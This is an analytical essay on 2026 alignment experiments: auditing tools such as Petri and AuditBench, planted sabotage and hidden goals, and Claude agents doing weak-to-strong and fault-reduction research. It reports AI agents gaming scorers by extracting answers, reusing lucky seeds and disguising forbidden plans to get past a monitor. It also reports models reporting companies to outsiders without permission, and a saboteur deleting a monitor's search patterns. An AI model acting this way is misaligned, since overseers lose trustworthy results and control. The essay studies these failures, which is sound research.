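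The individual findings are more convincing than the averages. In one set of scenarios, models working at fictional companies came across evidence of wrongdoing and sometimes reported it to outsiders without permission. Anthropic varied the details and found that models did this more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act. Some reported companies for harmless things, such as putting sugar in candy. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the findings couldn't be checked against a known answer, but anyone who reads the conversations can see what the models did. A low score is harder to interpret, because the auditor may not have tried a scenario that would trigger the behaviour.

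Anthropic says Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has relied on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has since handed the tool to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool now uses more than 170 seed instructions by default, with up to 30 turns each. Because tools like Petri score bad behaviour, developers can also train models to improve those scores.

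### Harder tests in 2026

The hidden-goal test uses only one model, so an agent may do well or badly for reasons peculiar to that model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties. They used two methods to plant each behaviour, and then two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses, passing if any matched the planted behaviour.

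With ordinary conversation alone, the agent passed about 37 percent of the time. The best tools raised this to just over 50 percent. These tools had another model write varied prompts, so that the agent saw more of what the target model could do. In one case, researchers had trained a model to be relentlessly positive, but only towards Anthropic staff. The agent noticed this only when a tool got the model to write messages in the voice of a user, some of which began by mentioning a job at Anthropic.

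Tools that look inside the network helped less consistently. Some reliably produced evidence of the planted behaviour, but the agent used them too rarely or could not tell the evidence from noise. Whether the agent found a behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. This makes it harder to predict how well auditors will do on real flaws, which nobody planted.

Sabotage is closer to what Yudkowsky fears. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI misbehaviour, stopped the crashes by deleting the patterns the program searched for. An agent based on Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman then had two hours to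 identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but left these warnings out when it summarised thousands of conversations at once. Bowman caught both by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The task was harder than usual because the harmless versions also behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic had released, but easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audits would probably catch a model that openly sabotaged the company, if a person took part.

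Another team returned to the original hidden-goal model with a new way of looking inside it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into English. They train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

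‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. As in 2023, an explanation counts as good if something else can use it to recover what the network did. The descriptions were good enough to account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. But they also contained invented details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for recurring themes.

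In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave this tool to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not let it search the hidden-goal model's training data. The agent found the goal 12 to 15 percent of the time with the tool and less than 3 percent without it. The 13 percent from 2025 came from an agent that could search the training data, which contained the fake Oxford study. A real hidden goal might not leave such a document behind. The two experiments also used different agents and different grading, so the figures are not directly comparable. An AI grader decided which reports succeeded, after two of the researchers adjusted its instructions to match their own judgements of 22 reports.

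Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the same tool helped researchers find a fault in it that nobody had planted. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. References to Russian appeared in the tool's descriptions of its activations well before the answer began, as though the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so they could confirm the explanation without trusting the tool.

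This case is also relevant to Yudkowsky's remark that reading a network's inner workings would not tell anyone how to build a better one, since here reading them led people to the cause of the problem. But answering in the wrong language is a visible, harmless fault with a simple cause, and a plan to deceive the developers might be hidden, harmful and complex in origin.

### Planted flaws and real ones

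Weak AI systems are useful for alignment research, if the ones in these experiments count as weak. They have found bad behaviour in models that millions of people use, and a developer now relies on them before every release. This refutes the 2022 claim if it is read as saying that weak systems give no useful help, but Yudkowsky never meant that.

It matters more whether an auditor can be trusted when it finds nothing. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden goal, and an auditor finds such goals 42 percent of the time, with no false alarms. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to about 6 percent. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes real hidden goals are as easy to find as planted ones. They could be harder to find, particularly if the model recognises the audit and behaves well until it is over.

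Some researchers are trying to make the tests more realistic. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark based on a real incident in which OpenAI agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board. Models start from the logs and try to reproduce 38 findings from a report on the incident. This removes the artificial flaw, but the test still depends on a completed investigation. For a model's real beliefs and goals, there may be nothing to compare the results with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about measuring whether a model thinks it is being tested. They could check that their measurements rose and fell when they should, but not whether any particular reading was right.

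## The April 2026 experiment in which AI agents did weak-to-strong research

When nobody knows the answer to a question, researchers can study a similar question whose answer they know and hide that answer during training. OpenAI's superalignment team did this in 2023 to explore how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave the same problem to a team of AI agents, which scored far higher than two of the researchers had.

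### How a weak model can teach a strong one

Developers usually align a model by having people rate its answers and then training it to give the kind of answer they rate highly. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they may not be able to if the answer is a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in advance by using a small model in place of the people.

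They first train the small model, the teacher, on correct answers. The teacher then labels a fresh set of examples and gets some of them wrong. They train a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone. Finally, they train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, which shows how well the student could have done with perfect supervision.

The student might learn to copy the teacher, including its mistakes. But a large model has already learned a lot from its earlier training on text. If it can write working programs, for example, it probably also has some internal representation of whether a program works. The teacher then only has to show the student which question to answer, and doesn't need to be right every time.

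Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets beyond its teacher:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test. If the teacher gets 60 percent of the questions right and the fully supervised student gets 80 percent, a PGR of 0.23 means the student gets 64.6 percent right (60 + 0.23 × 20), and a PGR of 0.97 means it gets 79.4 percent right. Even a PGR of 1 would not make the student reliable, since in this example it would get one question in five wrong.

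When GPT-4 learned from a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on standard language tests. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80 percent by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. On the task most like real alignment work, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

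Students also tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learned their teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment helped, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman model. Burns and colleagues wrote that stopping there "does not constitute a valid method". They also set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, so they could test the methods on something new.

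### How the agents worked

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two small open models from the Qwen family. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the student had four billion. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. Two of the researchers, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the 2023 paper.

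Wen and colleagues prepared three datasets. In one, the student judges which of two chatbot answers is better; in the others, it judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem or a program is correct. Each dataset came with one test similar to the training examples and another whose examples were harder or came from a different source. The main experiment used only the chatbot answers. They saved mathematics and coding for later tests because the agents kept finding ways to solve those two without using the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge.

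The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated sandbox with code for training models and for several earlier methods. An agent could propose an idea, write the program, train a student and analyse what went wrong in any order. It posted its findings to a forum that all nine could read and uploaded its code for the others to reuse. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), these posts were the agents' only messages to one another. The correct answers stayed on a remote server. An agent could send its student's predictions to the server as often as it wanted and get back a PGR each time.

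People still chose the problem, the scoring metric and the datasets. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

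The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed from plans into full experiments. Without prescribed steps, they ran small tests first and committed to an idea only if its main assumption held up. The agents also did much worse when given a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand, because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice.

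### What the agents found

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chatbot dataset, and their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days, the agents reached 0.97. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that scored 0.97. They later tried one of the five, EM Posterior, on a commercial model. It scored 0.78 in the original experiment, and it treats the teacher as more reliable on some questions than on others.

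1. Before any further training, ask the strong model which of two chatbot answers is better. Word the question in several ways, put the answers in both orders, and record how strongly the model leans towards one answer each time.
2. For each pair of answers, note how confident the teacher was, how far the strong model leaned on average, how much its leaning varied, and whether the two models agreed.
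3. Estimate how often the teacher errs on pairs of each kind. This does not require the correct answers, because a statistical procedure can look for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning to get a probability that each answer is the better one.
5. Train the student on these probabilities instead of on the teacher's labels.
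6. Use the trained student's predictions to improve the estimates of the teacher's errors, recalculate the probabilities and train again.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule:

P(A is better | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | A is better) × P(A is better)

The last term comes from the strong model's leaning. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80 percent chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. Suppose also that, on pairs like this one, the teacher chooses B 70 percent of the time when B is better and 40 percent of the time when A is. The probability that A is better is then

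0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.46 ≈ 0.70

so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher were more reliable, choosing B 90 percent of the time when B is better and only 10 percent when A is, the probability would drop to about 0.31 and the method would side with the teacher.

This is a sensible method that a human statistician might have proposed. Other methods were stranger. The one that scored 0.93 looks inside the strong model for a pattern that separates better answers from worse ones without any labels. It then makes small random changes to the model and favours those that make its judgements confident and keep them the same when the two answers swap places. The agents succeeded in some directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers could still understand the methods, and they report that understanding and checking them took far less time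 than inventing them would have. That fits Christiano's view that checking research is easier than producing it, at least when a score already shows which ideas are worth checking.

### Was the human baseline fair?

The comparison between 0.23 and 0.97 favors the agents in several ways. The two researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and started with working code for the old ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800. The researchers were also running the study, so they had less reason than an outside competitor to maximize the human score.

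One of the agents' simpler methods, which scored 0.68, makes the baseline look rather low. It trains the student on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, then more gently on all of them. The researchers had already tuned a method that trains on confident labels, so a modest change to it seems to have raised the score a lot. People with more time and permission to experiment might well have found that change.

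On the other hand, 0.23 is comparable to what experts had managed before. On the task of predicting people's preferences, Burns and colleagues reached 0.3 to 0.4 only by adding another round of training and using the correct answers to decide when to stop. Their models and data were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the problem was hard and the two researchers hadn't been careless.

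The difference in cost is also smaller than it looks from the agents' rate of $22 an hour. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers in their follow-up study, 112 hours of human work would cost $16,800, close to the agents' total bill. For about the same money, the agents worked many more hours, and anyone who wants still more can start more agents. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search a well-defined problem faster than two people can, but weak evidence that they have better ideas per hour.

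### How the agents cheated

The agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Another trick was to identify which AI model had written each program, since some models' programs were correct more often.

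Other hacks exploited the scorer. Some agents trained the same method many times with different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next round. Some changed their prediction on a single question and inferred the correct answer from whether the score rose.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions did not help much, because the agents used each one more carefully. Only very tight limits, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work, suppressed the hacks. Anthropic says it detected the hacks and disqualified those entries, but this covers only the hacks people recognised.

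Unlimited scoring can inflate results even if every agent is honest. Researchers use a test set, a collection of questions, once to measure a finished method, and a validation set repeatedly to choose between methods. The chosen method's validation score is partly luck, because they chose it for scoring well on those particular questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was "essentially" a validation set.

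In the earlier example, with accuracies of 60 and 80 percent, each PGR measured on a test of 1,000 questions would have a typical random error of about 0.07. If the agents tried 100 methods that all had a true PGR of 0.50, and the errors were independent, the best would score about 0.68 on average. This luck is too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily account for the last part of the rise, and repeatedly building on the luckiest result would inflate the score further.

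### What happened when the methods left home

The results on new datasets are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from the chatbot dataset and applied them to mathematics and coding, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged.

| | Chatbot answers | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-tuned method | 0.23 | not above about 0.2 for most methods | about half of the agents' 0.47 |
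| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' other method | not given | 0.75 | worse than no gain |

The best method held up well on mathematics, scoring 0.94, but lost about half of its score on coding. The mathematics score is the most convincing result in the study because the agents had not developed the method on mathematics problems, so they could not have fitted it to them. The other method made coding performance worse because it relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics.

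In a harder test, Wen and colleagues applied EM Posterior to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which answers people find helpful. The best version they tried improved the result by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues identify the method that failed as EM Posterior, which scored 0.78. The failure therefore does not show that the 0.97 method breaks down on a large model, and they report no attempt to find out whether it does. Accounts of this failure often get the method wrong. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the "winning method" had brought no significant improvement, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the failed method the agents' most effective.

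The researchers think the problem may be how they asked Sonnet 4 for its opinions. The method needs the strong model to clearly favor one answer, and on this data its preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. They had asked it to reply with only a single letter, A or B, and letting it reason first might have produced clearer opinions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They also accept a less flattering explanation, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

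### Does a small model resemble a human supervisor?

A method that worked on every model today might still fail for people supervising a superhuman one. Burns and colleagues pointed out two important differences in 2023. Today's strong models learned from text in which people had already discussed many of the test questions, so the knowledge may be unusually easy to bring out. A superhuman model would also probably be very good at predicting what human raters will say, including their mistakes, whereas today's large models have had little practice at predicting the mistakes of small ones. The superhuman model may therefore be much more likely to copy its supervisors.

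They found some evidence against the first worry. In one experiment, an image model that had learned from pictures without labels did considerably better than the older, weaker model that taught it to classify them. The student had never seen the right labels, so it cannot have been repeating them.

The quality of the teacher matters too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, finds that the main limits come from the weak teacher model and from what the training rewards. The teacher has to be fairly accurate, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. People judging work far beyond their understanding may meet neither condition.

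The Qwen student also had no evident reason to mislead anyone, a difference that matters more for Yudkowsky's argument. EM Posterior overrules the teacher when the student's opinion is firm enough, which is a good idea if the student is honest and better informed. If the student shaded its opinions to serve aims of its own, the method would give extra weight to the answers that people had most reason to distrust. In item 13, Yudkowsky warns of hidden problems like this one, and a high PGR on chatbot preferences is little evidence against them.

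The agents also chose their methods using a scorer that had the correct answers, which a human supervisor would lack. The finished methods do not use those answers. But Burns and colleagues treated early stopping as invalid when it relied on correct answers, and by that standard the search as a whole was not a valid way to supervise a superhuman model. It could still be a valid way to find a method on questions people can answer, for later use on questions they cannot. That works only if the method transfers, and the transfers from chatbot answers to coding and to Sonnet 4 were much easier than a transfer to questions people cannot answer.

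Anthropic does not claim to have solved the problem, and says the result is "certainly not a sign" that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. It chose this problem partly because a general solution would be unusually valuable. Developers could use it to train agents to judge research that has no score, and those agents could then take on harder parts of alignment. Three months earlier, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks of that sort, despite working on them for much of 2025. A weak-to-strong method that worked on them would be a serious candidate for decisive help, but the agents have not found one yet.

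### Outside assessments

No independent group appears to have published a replication, although the code and data are public. Outside researchers have mostly discussed what kind of achievement the experiment was. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* places it at an early stage of automation, in which agents improve a score while people decide whether the improvement is real and will carry over to other settings. At a later stage, agents would devise new research problems and measures themselves, as people did in 2023 with weak-to-strong supervision and PGR.

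*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the human comparison as "bounded" and argues that much AI research cannot be done by raising a score. Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than the one Wen and colleagues used. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for each question. They completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers firmly rejected both results.

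The original authors knew that AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample, but the way the agents failed is still informative. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats rather than redesigning it, and they left more than half of their budget for using the model unused. In the weak-to-strong experiment, by contrast, the agents could see within hours from a low PGR that an idea was not working.

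## The August 2026 experiment in which AI agents trained models to misbehave less

The April agents worked on a stand-in for a problem that people may face later, but the experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 dealt with faults that AI models already have, such as saying false things under pressure or giving way to a mistaken user. Chen and colleagues gave ten of these faults, one at a time, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, which looked for ways to train them out of small open models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into helping with something harmful). The August experiment covered more faults, tested the fixes in more ways and compared the agents with people.

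### One round of the loop

Five agents worked in parallel on each fault. A run went like this:

1. Four other agents search the literature and write a shared survey. Each entry is a short recipe for one published method, detailed enough to follow.
2. A research agent reads the survey, the results so far and a briefing. The briefing names the benchmarks and gives the model's current scores, but shows no test questions.
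3. The agent chooses a method and writes a short paper explaining why it should work, what data it needs and how the training will go. The system locks this paper before any result exists, so the agent can't make up a justification afterwards.
4. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or that take training examples from the agent itself or any larger model. A second monitor rejects the method if the code does something the paper does not describe.
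5. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate program scores the trained model and checks whether it has lost general ability.
7. The agent posts its result and code to a forum and leaderboard that all five share. It then begins again from step 2, remembering only what it wrote in a file of notes.

The agents kept going for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped rising.

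Some of these rules close loopholes that agents had used in April. In this experiment, an agent submits a trained model instead of answers, so it cannot use the scorer to work out the right answers. Without the ban on learning from larger models, an agent could have made a small model safer just by having it imitate Claude, which would not help anyone trying to align the most capable model in existence.

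### The score

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the room for improvement the training had used up:

closed share = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A perfect score is 1, so if a model was honest 60 percent of the time before training and 90 percent afterwards, training closed 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, of the gap. This measure is like PGR, except that it compares the model with a perfect score instead of with a fully supervised model.

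Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed shares. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. With closed shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.43, while the ordinary mean is 0.63. If the third share were zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, while the ordinary mean would still be 0.6.

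Chen and colleagues also tried having agents work on a single benchmark, but the resulting methods generalised poorly. One team of agents closed 71 percent of the gap on a test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. Its method did well on one unseen test of prompt injection, but closed only 2 percent of the gap on another and made the model worse on a third. Each of three other teams raised its score on a single jailbreak benchmark, but its winning method made almost no difference on average on the benchmarks it had not seen. How well a fix generalises therefore depends a lot on which tests people choose at the start.

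### Results on the ten faults

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% |
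| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
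| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

The names of some faults sound more alarming than the behaviour they describe. The models had between two and seven billion parameters, and one that repeats a falsehood because a user offered it a $200 tip is not carrying out a plan. The power-seeking tests consist partly of text adventure games. These faults are real and being able to fix them is useful, but Yudkowsky's worry about deception concerns a model that misleads its developers for its own reasons.

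After April, it was not very surprising that agents could raise a score, so the tests they could not see are more informative. For each fault, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from the agents, and on all ten the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model. Some of these hidden benchmarks were quite different from the visible ones, such as the one for prompt injection, which had the model using tools as an agent. The one for power seeking was just a different set of games from the same collection. Chen and colleagues required each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. They regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so a good result on one does not mean that the method fixes the other.

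The methods also worked when Chen and colleagues used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. That is encouraging, since the April agents' EM Posterior method had failed to improve a commercial model. But the largest model in Chen and colleagues' test had only 14 billion parameters.

The auditing tool Petri provided the cleanest check, because nobody had used its scores to choose the methods. Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmarks to pick which leading methods to test further. In Petri's tests, the trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

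The improvement was much larger for prompt injection than for deception. Petri's judge scored each model from 1 to 10, with 1 the safest. On prompt injection, training lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, closing 86 percent of the distance to 1, which is close to the 79 percent closed on the benchmarks. On deception, it lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, closing about 28 percent of the distance, although the same method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. The agents' search therefore made the model more honest, but the later part of the search seems to have produced gains that show up only on the benchmarks.

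To make sure that the models stayed useful, Chen and colleagues tested them on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected any method that caused a clear drop. With only a few hundred questions per test, this check could not reliably detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. Any single drop could be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell. The method that closed 96 percent of the gap on reward hacking also lowered its model's mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues first wrote that their methods preserved general capability and later changed this to "largely preserving" it.

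### What the agents came up with

The target model, Gemma-2-2B, can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may still say Sydney if a user presses it to or if it has to continue a document that says so. The agent's winning method for reducing deception first records the model's answers to neutral questions. It then adds pressure to the same questions and trains the model to give its original answers.

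Training of this kind could teach the model to ignore or contradict whatever a user adds. The agent therefore built pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement in them was true or false. It trained the model to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, so the model could work out which to do only from whether the statement was true. It also mixed in harmless formatting instructions that the model had to follow.

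This is careful work, and a good human researcher could have done it. The best human proposal for reducing deception had the same central idea of training the model towards its own honest answers. The proposal differed mainly in concentrating on the questions where the model had given in.

Most of the agents' methods were variations on published ones. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents' skill was in refining these techniques over many attempts. For sycophancy, they produced cleaner training examples by using a tool that shifts the model's internal activity away from flattery. The agents closed no more than 6 percent of the gap on sycophancy when Chen and colleagues restricted them to plain imitation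 of example answers, compared with 26 percent when they could use any training technique.

In one variation, a judge running on Claude Sonnet 5 rejected any proposal it found too predictable, and the agents came up with more original ones. They did better on the sycophancy benchmarks than without the judge, and equally well on power seeking. In the Petri audits, however, the more original method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

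### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. On sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 26 percent of the gap and the best human idea closed 12 percent.

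The human researchers wrote down methods but never got to run them. This was a severe handicap because the score was a geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that improved two benchmarks and slightly worsened a third scored zero. An agent that scored zero would find out which benchmark had caused it and try again. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though some of those ideas may have needed only a small correction.

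The agents needed corrections too. On the four faults where a human idea scored above zero and passed the check, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea, so their early ideas were no better than the best human ideas and were often worse. Chen and colleagues emphasise the average across all seven faults, 6.4 hours, but on two of the other three the agents only had to score above zero.

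Luck may also have raised the agents' result, because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores, while people submitted between one and seven ideas per fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and say they do not treat this as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's announcement makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. It says that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 percent, but the first figure averages several runs of the agents' best method, while the second averages all six human ideas. The announcement also says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. That method closed 82 percent of the gap in the main run, so the best human proposal must have closed about 68 percent. The agents' best method was therefore ahead of the best human proposal by about 14 points, instead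 of 65.

The agents were clearly cheaper than human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs, while a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find. That seems reasonable given their results, although they did not test having people refine the agents' methods.

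The experiment also tested whether people could help at the beginning. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of the human ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks did not help either. The agents tried a wider range of methods at first, but within about 20 attempts they had converged as much as the other teams.

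However, all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so even those that chose their own direction had human ideas to work from. In a smaller test on sycophancy without internet access, agents scored 29 percent with the survey and 21 percent without it, but there was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance. People also chose the faults and the benchmarks, and read samples of questions and answers to check that the benchmarks measured what they were supposed to. For a well-studied fault with good tests, agents may not need a person to suggest where to start, because they can find starting points in the literature.

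### Training a model as capable as the trainer

In the main experiment, a strong model improved much weaker ones. But for each generation of AI to help align the next, weaker models must be able to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model.

Fixing one fault can make another worse, so the agent had to work on all ten together. Its score came from Petri audits, and it could create training data but not new training techniques. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made a fault significantly worse, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more likely to mention that it was being tested.

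Similar experiments on two open models show why they checked for refusals. Twelve agents spent a week on each model, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Chen and colleagues changed the score slightly, because one behaviour that failed to improve would otherwise have reduced it to zero:

score = (number of behaviours improved / 10) × (geometric mean of the closed shares for those behaviours)

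On the smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable attempt scored 22 percent. Another attempt scored 48 percent but was rejected because the model had started refusing harmless requests, and 69 of the 73 rejected attempts had the same problem. Without the check for these refusals, the agents would have more than doubled their safety score by making the model less helpful.

The agent tried more than 50 solutions on the early version of Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 percent of the gap between the early model's audit result and a perfect one. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, closed 72 percent, so by this measure a single AI agent achieved nine-tenths as much as Anthropic's whole process.

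This is the most striking result in the study, but there are several reasons for caution. One is that Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it trained. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158. The result shows that a model can help train its near equal, which is useful if developers use each model to train a slightly more capable one. It provides little evidence about whether a model can help train one that it cannot understand.

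Anthropic had also given the early model some training on alignment-related data before the experiment. The model may already have learned most of what it needed, so that a few thousand examples were enough to bring out that learning in its behavior. Nobody has reported what the same agent could do with a model without that earlier training.

The biggest weakness is that the headline figure is the same Petri audit score that the agent was trying to improve and used to choose its best attempt. In the main experiment, Petri was an independent check, and it showed a much smaller gain on deception than the benchmarks did. Anthropic's production training also had to address faults outside this audit, such as political bias. On a different audit, the agent's 65 percent would probably shrink more than the released model's 72 percent. New tests written by people who had not seen the agent's work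 would show how much of the 65 percent is real.

For the same reason, Anthropic's claim that the agent's solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure is hard to interpret. The agent used far fewer examples, but for a narrower job. Chen and colleagues more modestly compare the solution with two published training processes, which used about 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons between answers, and say their result does not apply to alignment as a whole. They also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks.

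The rule against remarking on being tested also has a gap, because a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so.

### Thirty-nine attempts to cheat

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. None of the 39 became a winning method, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard.

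Most of the cheating was mild. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Human researchers do this too, and some wouldn't call it cheating. In ten cases an agent wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight an agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the monitor. Some attempts are counted in more than one of these groups. One agent planned to copy a feature of a sycophancy test and worked out beforehand how to defend this as a generic pattern.

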